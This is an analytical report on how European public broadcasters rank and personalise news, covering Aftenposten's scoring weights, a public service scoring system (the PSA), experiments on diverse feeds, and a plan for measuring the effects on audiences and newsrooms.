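A broadcaster that doesn't want to ignore its audience can blend editorial points with predicted clicks. The two have to be on the same scale first. For the three articles in the earlier example, one simple method is to divide each click probability by the highest one, 8%, and each value score by the maximum of 20. If w is the weight on values, then

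blended score = (1 − w) × (click probability ÷ 8%) + w × (points ÷ 20)

| Article | Clicks, rescaled | Values, rescaled | Blend at w = 0.4 | Blend at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the film star's divorce | 1.000 | 0.15 | 0.660 | 0.490 |
| B, the rural hospitals | 0.375 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.570 |
| C, the city in a heatwave | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.555 | 0.520 |

The order changes from A, C, B at a weight of 0.4 to B, C, A at 0.6, and the whole reversal happens between 0.50 and 0.56. An engineer cannot determine from the data which side of that range is right, so the weight is an editorial decision, and the broadcaster should publish it.

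It should also publish the scaling. Suppose an editor withdraws article A, the divorce story. The highest click probability becomes 5%, so B's rescaled clicks rise to 0.6 and C's to 1. With w still 0.6, B scores 0.66 and C scores 0.67, so C overtakes B even though neither story has anything to do with A. Scaling against a fixed reference point, such as 8% every day, prevents this.

No weight in this formula puts C first, but multiplying clicks by value points does. For every 10,000 visitors who see it, A gets 800 clicks worth 3 points each, or 2,400 points. On the same basis, B gets 4,200 points and C gets 4,500. The product estimates how much value reaches readers, which suits a broadcaster that has promised both quality and reach. But a story with almost no predicted readers can't rank first, however good it is.

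Few publishers reveal their weights. The Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, a commercial title, is an exception. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, describe the formula it used for most of its front page in a test in the winter of 2023–24:

| Part of the score | Same order for everyone | Personalised order |
|---|---|---|
| Recent number of clicks | 50% | 40% |
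| Freshness, combined with a news value set by journalists | 25% | 20% |
| Click-through rate on the front page | 25% | 20% |
| Predicted interest of the individual reader | none | 20% |

Journalists' ratings and freshness together make up a quarter of the standard score, and audience behaviour makes up the other three-quarters. Editors also have power beyond these weights. They choose which articles the software may use, place the first four and another three or four further down by hand, and can override the rules. A team that included a deputy manager from the news desk set the weights by judgment.

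### Where personalisation enters

*Aftenposten* adds each reader's predicted interest to a score that is the same for all readers. If predicted interest has a weight of 20%, a story that leads another by more than 25 points out of 100 on the shared score stays ahead for every reader. A public broadcaster could choose its weight by first deciding how large an editorial lead personalisation should never overturn.

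The effect on clicks was modest in the 34-day test with about 58,000 subscribers. Those with the personalised order clicked on 1.2% more articles and saw 11.7% fewer in all. The software learned from the previous three weeks of clicks and left out articles with fewer than 100 clicks, so it had little basis for finding readers who might want a story about a small minority.

The BBC sometimes separates choosing programmes from ordering them. On its video service iPlayer, editors select the programmes for the "New and Trending" row, and software orders them by each viewer's past use, as Iordache and colleagues report. The software cannot add programmes that the editors left out. But if only the first few items are visible, its ordering still determines which of the selected programmes most people see.

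Swedish Radio uses editors' scores to order its news playlists and a separate recommendation engine, which it built with EBU colleagues, to make automatic suggestions elsewhere. In 2020, Zachrison hoped to later offer playlists based on users' behaviour and stated interests, provided that all listeners would still hear the day's most important news.

### Rules for the whole list

These formulas all score stories separately, so a broadcaster that wants a varied page has to re-rank the sorted list by choosing stories one at a time, with each choice depending on those already made.

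Suppose a page has four places and the day's best stories have 17, 16, 16, 14 and 13 points. The first three are all about energy prices. Without a rule, the system selects the top four, for a total of 63 points. A limit of two stories per subject replaces the third energy story with the 13-point story, which lowers the total to 60. If the page must also have a story about an under-reported group, and the best of these has 11 points, it replaces the 13-point story and the total falls to 58. Together, the two rules lower the total by five points, and editors can judge whether the variety justifies the loss.

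A strict limit works badly on the day a war breaks out, when readers need more than two stories about it. A softer rule subtracts points for each story on the same subject already on the page, so an outstanding third story can still get in. Re-ranking has to come after personalisation, because sorting a balanced list by each reader's tastes may push all the stories that provide the balance to the bottom.

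Some rules protect people rather than add variety. The BBC builds "business rules" into its recommenders that can promote certain items, block old ones, or lower the rank of programmes about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders so that they appear only when highly relevant. Iordache and colleagues note that the BBC could use the same mechanism to promote diverse programmes or simply popular ones, so outsiders need to know which rules are in force.

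Other broadcasters measure variety across a catalogue or a person's viewing. In slides about the German broadcaster ZDF, Grün (2023) lists coverage (how much of the catalogue people are shown), novelty (how often they get niche material), diversity, and serendipity (how often they get something outside their known interests). ZDF planned to test these aims on a row of newly available programmes that staff had previously filled by hand, using a multi-armed bandit. This method mostly shows what has worked best so far, by whatever measure the broadcaster chooses, but sometimes tries other items to learn how people respond. New programmes therefore get a chance before they have a record of clicks.

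The Flemish broadcaster VRT gives each user of its video service a taste score from 0 to 100. The score is 0 for someone who watches only one of six categories, such as fiction, and 100 for someone who divides their viewing evenly among all six. The software gently nudges people towards a broader mix. But the categories are mostly genres, so a viewer could reach 100 without encountering an unfamiliar opinion. When Iordache and colleagues did their interviews in 2024, VRT's software also gave a programme about how sport builds communities the same value as a football match. One director wanted to score such programmes higher, which would bring VRT closer to the PSA's approach.

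### Build, share or buy

A broadcaster can apply its own weights and rules only if its software allows it. For *Designing personalisation of European public service media (PSM)*, Fieiras-Ceide, Vaz-Álvarez and Túñez-López (2023) interviewed managers at 14 broadcasters between December 2021 and November 2022 and found no common approach.

| Approach | Broadcasters at the time | Main reason or experience |
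|---|---|---|
| Mostly build | VRT, RTBF, SVT, NPO, Yle | Yle wanted to understand its systems thoroughly |
| Share, through PEACH | RTS, Bayerischer Rundfunk | RTS was not fully satisfied and wanted more individual results |
| Buy | RAI, RTVE, France Télévisions, BBC, DR, RTÉ | RAI wanted a system quickly, without the cost of a development team |
| Combine own expertise with partners | ZDF | It could not create the whole algorithm alone |

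The BBC was planning to leave its suppliers to gain control and transparency, and by 2024 it was developing its own algorithms. DR's manager disagreed that bought systems are uncontrollable and said DR's had worked well. People at DR ranked the news where editorial judgment mattered most, and software ranked the rest. This reduces the risk of buying a system, because the supplier's formula doesn't decide the top stories.

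PEACH, the EBU's shared platform, began at Bayerischer Rundfunk. The Fix lists Swedish Radio, Deutschlandradio and Lithuania's LRT among the broadcasters using PEACH. PEACH matches content to users, whereas the PSA rates the content, so a broadcaster could combine them, for example by using the PSA to select stories and PEACH to order them.

Sharing a formula has a drawback when broadcasters have different duties, as AEP's members do, but they can share the scores without it. The EBU could rate each story once, and each newsroom could set its own weights, cut-offs and half-life. For example, a regional station could give cross-border relevance a weight of zero and still use the other three scores.

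German public broadcasters are sharing more technology, though mainly for streaming. In heise online's *re:publica 25* (2025), ARD and ZDF describe a joint platform whose feed and recommendations use "transparent public algorithms" developed in-house. D64's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme zivilgesellschaftlicher Organisationen im Rahmen des Drei-Stufen-Tests* (2026), a joint statement by civil society groups, welcomes the closer cooperation between ZDF, ARD and Deutschlandradio on the project, Streaming OS, but criticises some of ZDF's wider online plans as too timid.

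A system does not need the most advanced model. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on ARD's video service. A modern neural network looked most accurate on past data, but in live tests a simple method that identifies similar items from usage patterns did best on both engagement and public value measures. Keeping public value in the design may be the harder part. In *Balancing Needs and Values*, van Es and Nguyen (2026) found that people working on Dutch news recommenders tend to prioritize technical features that serve immediate business goals, for practical reasons and without ill intent.

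### What editors and readers can correct

Editors at Swedish Radio who disagree with a story's place change its ratings and refresh the item, without having to move it by hand, as Zachrison explains in Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*. They might do this because the event turned out to be bigger than it first seemed, or because the reporter has added a new element. At Finland's Yle, the newsroom can overrule the personalised order when it thinks a story is so important that as many people as possible should know about it.

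Changing a rating to move a story keeps the ranking consistent with its stated rules, but it can corrupt the ratings. An editor at YEP News who wants an election report higher on the page might raise its diversity score from 1 to 4. Corrections are meant to help the PSA improve, so this one would give it a false example of diversity. Editors therefore need two controls, one to correct wrong scores and another to promote a story for any other reason. The second should leave the score unchanged and record who used it and why.

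Editors can check the reasons for a PSA score, while readers of YEP News get a general explanation of the criteria. That explanation doesn't include cut-offs or weights, so readers can learn which criteria the PSA uses but can't work out why a particular story is missing. They can also send feedback on any article through a form and report a bad translation with a button.

VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires it to be open about its recommendation algorithms and to let users view and manage their data. It tried explanatory labels on some programmes in 2021 and later expanded the explanation in its privacy policy. The Flemish media regulator judged that VRT had met both requirements in 2022, but the manager of its video service still wanted to tell users more clearly why they get specific recommendations.

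Such labels may not change what people open. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a 24-day test on the Dutch news service Blendle in which giving reasons for recommendations did not significantly affect how often readers opened articles, possibly because the reasons were not prominent enough. But explanations also let people object. If a broadcaster published its weights, cut-offs, half-lives and list rules, along with the scores of the stories it left out, a journalist or a minority association could recalculate the page and see which decision had kept a story off it.

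## Measure the effects on audiences and newsrooms

A broadcaster can publish every weight and cut-off and still not know whether its selection helps anybody. It has to find out whether people read the chosen stories, whether reading them benefits those people or public debate, and how scoring affects journalism. The answers can differ, since a page may gain readers who learn nothing from it. Reporters may also change how they work because of scores the public never sees.

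### What traffic figures can show

The most encouraging result comes from Swedish Radio, which analysed 32,600 news clips. Zachrison told The Fix that clips with both a high general news value and a high rating for public service values had 30–40% more listening.

This doesn't show that public service values attract listeners, because the software uses the same ratings to order the playlist. Highly rated clips come earlier, and someone who stops after three minutes hears only the first two or three clips. Suppose any clip gets 1,350 plays in first place and 1,000 in fifth. If highly rated clips always came first and the others fifth, the highly rated ones would get 35% more plays even if no listener cared about the qualities behind the ratings.

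The figure also combines two ratings. A clip about the fall of a government would attract many listeners whether or not the reporter was on location. To isolate the effect of public service values, Swedish Radio would have to compare clips with the same news value and life span, and play them in random order to part of its audience.

The figures for AEP mostly measure activity. Jiménez and López Garrido reported 42,841 stories and the 39,399 republications by spring 2024. Their slides don't define "stories", but editors shared about 41 stories a day, which would add up to nearly the same total since July 2021, so the figure probably counts shared stories. If so, each shared story was republished 0.92 times on average. The two stories in their showcase each ran on five other broadcasters' sites, so many others must not have been republished. If every republished story had run on five sites,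 only about 18% of the shared stories would have been republished.

Republication brought the showcase story from Spain's RTVE 4,064 more views, roughly doubling its total. That is about 800 for each of the five other sites, well above the average of about 300 per republication. The figures also lack a comparison with the sites' own stories. If the Bavarian site had run one of its own in the same place, that story might have had far fewer views or far more. The slides leave out how often the sites showed the headlines, how long people read, and who the readers were.

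None of this concerns the PSA, which was only reaching its first trial version that spring. No analysis of traffic to PSA-rated articles appears to have been published. YEP News has the scores and can count clicks, so a simple analysis should be feasible. It would compare stories that held the same place on the page for the same length of time and check whether those with higher scores drew more or fewer readers. The result would help settle whether clicks and editorial value conflict on a public service news site, which the evidence from Facebook and Upworthy could not do. YEP News sends readers to the original publisher's page, so the EBU would probably need the publishers' help to learn whether readers finished the article.

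### Trials with real readers

The usual way to isolate the effect of a ranking is an A/B test, in which a site randomly assigns readers to two versions and compares what they do. Higley and colleagues note that such tests are comparatively rare in research on news recommendation, where most studies use records of past clicks.

An early test of an editorial value took place at a Dutch financial newspaper in 2019 (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020; summarised in Holzleitner and colleagues' review of earlier trials). For ten days, about 1,108 readers received recommendations based on the content of articles. For one group, the software also rewarded "dynamism", which mainly meant newer articles. That group's recommendations were more recent, diverse and surprising, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

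The Dutch trial showed that a newspaper could add an editorial value without an obvious loss of relevance. But freshness is an easy value to reward, because readers of financial news already want it. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest loss of relevance.

A Japanese trial published in 2021 comes closer to testing what the PSA does. According to the same review, Iizuka and colleagues used experts and a set of rules to sort articles by quality on the country's most popular news app. They found that low-quality articles often had a high CTR, but that people were less likely to finish them. In a test with around a million users, they then limited one group's recommendations to high-quality articles. CTR, conversions and sales went up. The researchers were studying how article quality affects the surrounding advertising, so the trial doesn't show what readers learned. But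 it suggests that a commercial site can filter articles by quality before personalising recommendations without losing money.

Holzleitner and colleagues' own test at *Aftenposten* had far more data than the Dutch one. These are some of the results for the shared order and the order that gave 20% of the weight to each reader's predicted interest:

| Measure | Shared order | Personalised order |
|---|---|---|
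| Articles seen per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Articles opened per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| CTR | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Time spent per opened article | 103 seconds | 105 seconds |
| Different articles shown per day, across all readers | 142 | 245 |
| Share of a reader's clicks that went to popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The CTR rose by almost 15%, nearly all of it because readers scrolled less. If they had opened 11.9 articles and still seen 22.5, the CTR would have risen only to about 53%. The researchers take the drop in scrolling as a sign that people found what they wanted sooner. This is plausible, since readers opened slightly more articles and were no more likely to leave them at once. For a public broadcaster, though, less scrolling also has a drawback, because people pick up some of the news from the headlines of articles they don't open.

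The results on variety are also mixed. Personalisation spread both the articles shown and the clicks slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections, and many more articles were shown to at least one reader. Yet the politics section, previously the ninth most shown, dropped out of the top ten, and football entered it. These figures leave out the articles that editors placed by hand. Editors can't use a measure of evenness to judge whether the sections that gained deserved to.

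*Aftenposten* kept the personalised order after the test. A broadcaster considering the PSA can learn mainly about measurement from the trial, because journalists' ratings carried little weight in both groups' rankings. The researchers didn't measure whether subscribers stayed longer, and they studied only established, paying readers on mobile phones.

Measuring only the recommended stories can mislead as well. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a trial of a new method at Google News, published in 2010, with 10,000 users over 34 days. Users visited 14% more often and CTR on the recommended stories rose by 30%, but CTR for the homepage as a whole did not rise. The recommendations had apparently taken clicks from other parts of the page. A broadcaster that looked only at its box of PSA stories could mistake such a shift for new readers.

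Many people also never use the recommendations. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, examined 17,512 clicks recorded over six months on a mobile news app. Of the clicks Park could compare with that day's list of recommendations, only 11.3% were on a listed article. Lists of the same length drawn at random from the day's articles would have matched 9.1%. Readers reached many articles through headlines, category tabs, search and notifications instead. The records show which articles the software listed, but not whether they appeared on anyone's screen.

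Park also compared the variety of the recommendation lists with the variety of the articles people opened. Someone who opens five articles can't cover ten subjects, while a list of 100 easily can, so Park drew random samples from each reader's recommendations, with as many articles as the reader had opened. This narrowed the gap, but among the 251 people with enough data, reading was still more concentrated than the recommendations. The difference was about the same as going from reading five categories equally to reading three or four. A broadcaster therefore can't show that people read varied news just by reporting that its recommendations are varied.

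### Does it do readers any good?

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) tested whether a politically varied selection of news changes the people who read it. They recruited 265 people in German-speaking Switzerland to use a news app for five weeks. The app carried articles from six outlets, from the left-wing *WOZ* to the right-wing *Weltwoche*, and hid their sources. One group got articles that matched their own politics, a second got articles from across the political spectrum, and a control group got the newest articles first. The software placed each article on the spectrum according to the politics of the people who read and liked it, without analysing the text.

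The final analysis covers 151 people: 35 with the narrow selection, 28 with the diverse one and 88 in the control group. People with the diverse selection read articles further from their own position. They used the app about as much as the others and found the news about as useful. They also agreed more strongly with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views". But their political participation and self-rated knowledge were no higher.

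The effect on tolerance depended on people's politics. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference between the diverse group and the control group, on a five-point scale, is

difference = 1.44 − 2.57 × position

where position runs from 0 (most conservative) to 1 (most liberal). This gives a gain of 1.4 points for the most conservative, 0.2 in the middle and a loss of 1.1 for the most liberal. The researchers write only of a smaller increase among liberals, but their figures imply that some liberals became less tolerant. With 28 people in the diverse group, neither end of the line is reliable.

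Other features of the study also make it hard to rely on. The groups didn't differ in how varied they thought the news was, although their reading records differed. The researchers sent the final survey only to people who had used the app for at least three hours or rated many articles, so anyone who disliked the selection enough to give up is missing. A comparison of 28 people with 88 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for five weeks of news.

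*Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (Heitz, Lischka and colleagues, 2023) reports a second experiment, which many of the same researchers ran during the campaign for Lower Saxony's state election on 9 October 2022. It was part of Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* project. Software identified the parties in each article. A control group of 65 people saw the news as published, while 78 others saw news about small parties first.

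In *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, a conference poster, Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023) report that the second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and other small parties. Knowledge differed between the groups for the Liberals and the far right, and the researchers conclude that people know more when they see news about small parties. Party preferences did not differ. More people voted for the Social Democrats in one group than in the other, but the researchers attribute this to the preferences of the people in that group. With groups of this size, the study could reliably detect only differences in votes of more than 20 percentage points, so it may have missed a politically important effect of the ranking. The researchers also report in the published paper that people who read a lot about a party sometimes changed their attitude to its issues. This is weaker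 evidence than the comparison between groups because participants decided for themselves how much to read.

*It ain't easy* (Mattis, Masur and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which found the smallest effects. It divided 715 people into six groups, whose news feeds used more or less emotionally activating language and gave little, some or a lot of room to alternative (minority) voices. Snurb (2024), in *Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification*, reports from a conference talk by Mattis that the news concerned a Dutch law on transgender people. The feeds had at best very small effects on support for the policy, acceptance of the outcome, tolerance of other groups and willingness to take part in politics.

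With about 240 people at each level of alternative voices, this experiment could reliably detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so its finding of little effect is stronger evidence than the same finding would be in the smaller studies. But people saw the feed only once, so the experiment does not rule out a gradual effect. Someone who hears regularly from a minority over several years may change how they think about that minority.

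Very diverse feeds may also have made readers less satisfied. Meese and Herbertson quote the study as finding "limited appetite for extreme versions" of recommenders based on the critical model of democracy, which the PSA's diversity criterion resembles. Using that criterion as one of several would carry little risk of this, but an editor who filled a page with the stories that score highest on diversity might lose the readers those stories are meant to reach.

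Two Belgian experiments tested how readers respond to variety within a single article. In *Diverse news, diverse perceptions?*, Flemish readers did not find an article more credible when it included more people and viewpoints. A one-sided article moved readers towards its view, while readers of an article with several views mostly considered the ones they already held. *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* (2026), with 208 participants, also found that people noticed a wide range of viewpoints but gave more credit to one-sided articles that agreed with them. If one-sided articles persuade readers, broadcasters that rely on balance over time have a problem, because someone who sees only the first half of a balanced series may end up further from the middle than before.

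These experiments give a broadcaster better grounds to promise that a more varied selection will inform people than that it will make them more tolerant. People who see more about small parties can learn who those parties' candidates are within a few weeks. The effect on how people feel about one another is much less certain, and no experiment has yet tested it with PSA scores.

### How scoring changed reporting in Sweden

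The best evidence on newsrooms comes from Swedish Radio, where researchers followed the rating system between 2018 and 2023. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026) argues that the categories journalists had to fill in had more effect on the organisation than the software that sorted the clips.

Reporters learned from the form what their employer valued. Swedish Radio wanted its news to be distinctive, so the form had categories for sound that conveys a place and the reporter's presence there. After Swedish Radio introduced the system, reporters worked less from their desks and used sound more inventively.

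In principle, a newsroom could get much of the software's effect on reporting from a paper rating form. A broadcaster could test this by giving some desks only the form and others the form plus automatic sorting. If reporting changed equally in both groups, the broadcaster would know that the software was useful for ordering stories but not for improving them.

An ethnography is good at showing how a change came about, because the researcher watches people work and hears their reasons, but it is less good at showing how large the change was. Swedish Radio had no comparable newsroom without the form, and much else happened in those five years, including a pandemic that affected how often reporters could go out. More presence also isn't always better journalism, since a reporter who spends a week reading court records may uncover a scandal without recording any sound on location.

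The ratings also gave managers data about journalists' work. *Managing Public Service* (Rolandsson et al., 2022), which draws on observations and interviews with managers, reports that they came to value the project for this data, although its outward purpose was to sort news automatically. The project made the organisation easier to audit and helped to standardise how newsrooms across the country judged the news. Nobody had planned these uses at the start. The 2026 article describes a continuing loop in which journalists' ratings produce data that managers use to intervene.

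Some monitoring is reasonable, because a public broadcaster has promised to account for its work and a manager who sees that one region never reports from its villages can act on it. But when managers use the ratings to judge desks, the staff who fill in the form have a reason to rate their own work generously, which makes the ratings less useful for sorting.

The PSA could produce similar data on a larger scale. It gives four scores to every story, and an analyst could average them by newsroom, desk or reporter. A football desk would score low on forward-looking content, and a reporter who covers the courts might seem narrow compared with a colleague who writes features. The EBU also hopes to use the PSA in discussions with policymakers. If a government took broadcasters' average scores into account when setting their budgets, editors would have a strong reason to raise the scores by any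 means. A broadcaster should therefore decide before the launch who may see scores for individual reporters, and it should keep those scores out of staff appraisals.

### Writing to the criteria or gaming them

The EBU wants journalists to eventually use the PSA to build its objectives into their stories, so a rise in scores after the PSA is introduced could mean that it is working.

Suppose a reporter has a press release about a town's new school meals. To score well on the depth rubric, her article needs an expert and a second named source, so she calls a nutritionist, who says the portions are too small for teenagers. She also finds a town abroad that dropped the same supplier. The article scores higher because she did more reporting, and parents learn something they can use.

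A colleague with the same press release might add two sentences without doing any more reporting. One mentions that food production affects the climate, to try to earn a point for one of the eight listed challenges. The other quotes the mayor, which can earn the point for testimony on diversity. These additions may raise the scores without telling readers anything new. A Swedish Radio reporter could do the equivalent by conducting every interview by phone and then recording the introduction in the street outside the office.

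A practical test of a change to an article is whether it would be worth making if nobody scored the article. Points that require a day of reporting are hard to fake, but newsrooms may be tempted to add a single sentence just to earn a point. The designers can reduce this temptation by setting stricter criteria for the easy points, such as the one for testimony.

Language models make it easier to game editorial scores. Mel and Noir have published the PSA's instructions, so anyone can give them to a chatbot with a draft and ask for revisions until the draft scores 5. Secrecy would make this harder, but a public broadcaster that hides the grounds for its choices breaks its promise of accountability. Checking the results is better protection. Holzleitner and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring the data to stop journalists gaming audience metrics for short-term gains, and the same advice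 applies to editorial scores.

To check the PSA's scores, editors from other newsrooms can rate a random sample of stories every few months without seeing those scores. Suppose the model's average for depth rises from 2.4 to 3.1 in a year, while the editors' average for the same stories rises only from 2.4 to 2.5. Most of the rise in the model's average then comes from changes that editors don't count as depth. If both averages rise together, the journalism has probably improved. The sample should mix older stories with new ones to show whether the editors have become stricter or more lenient.

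### A measurement plan

The plan should start with a comparison group. A site could randomly assign visitors to its current page, a page selected with PSA scores, or a page selected by predicted clicks. Editors would place the same top stories on all three so nobody misses essential news. Headlines and pictures should be equally good on each page, or the trial will partly measure presentation.

A broadcaster that wants everyone to see the same page can instead choose one version at random for each day. This trial needs to run longer, because a single big event can distort a day's figures.

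The number of participants depends on how small an effect the broadcaster wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a trial needs roughly

people per group = 16 ÷ d²

Detecting a difference of 0.25 takes 256 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,600. Surveys on that scale cost money, but the broadcaster would probably learn nothing from a trial with 30 people per group. The trial should also run for longer than the experiments so far. Heitz and colleagues, whose study in Switzerland lasted five weeks, suggest half a year or more.

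Clicks belong in the results, alongside outcomes that clicks can't measure:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Did the site gain readers or only move them around? | Visits and reading on the whole site, not only in the recommended box |
| Did people see the stories? | Separate records of what the software listed, what appeared on screen and what people opened |
| Did they learn anything? | A short quiz on the week's news, with the same questions for every group |
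| Was it worth their time? | Ratings from readers some time after they finish a story |
| Did journalism change? | Blind ratings by outside editors, the number and kind of sources, and time spent reporting |

The quiz should include stories that only some groups saw displayed prominently. If readers of the PSA page know more about rural hospitals but less about a change in income tax, the broadcaster needs both results to judge the trade-off. It should also write down beforehand what result would make it abandon or change the system, and which outcome matters most, because with 20 outcomes and the usual threshold for statistical significance, one is likely to look like a success by chance.

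Testing the effect on newsrooms requires a different comparison, because all reporters in a newsroom would soon know what earns a high score. Broadcasters could introduce the PSA at different times, in random order, and compare newsrooms that have it with those still waiting. AEP has too few members for precise results, but this would still be better than comparing each newsroom only with its own past.

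Broadcasters also need to check repeatedly whom they reach. The published trials are of little help because they leave out people who rarely look at the news, although the promise of universality includes them. *Aftenposten* studied paying readers, the Swiss experiment excluded light users, and subscribers to POPROX, the research newsletter, chose to sign up. At *Aftenposten*, personalisation raised CTR by 21% among the most active readers but by only 10% among the least active.

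Total traffic can hide the loss of readers from a small group. Suppose 400 people from a majority and 100 from a minority visit a site each week, and each reads four stories, for a total of 2,000 readings. After a change in the ranking, half of the minority readers leave and the other 50 read two stories each, but the total is still 2,000 because the majority readers average 4.75.

The broadcaster can't explain such a loss from the site's records, which contain nothing about people who stay away and often little about the background of those who come. It needs a survey of the whole population, perhaps twice a year, that asks people whether they used the service and whether it covered anything that concerned them. The survey must also include extra people from small groups. In an ordinary sample of 2,000, a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 40 members, and an estimate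 of its weekly reach could be off by 15 percentage points either way. With 400 members, the margin falls to about five points, which is small enough for the broadcaster to notice when a group begins to leave.
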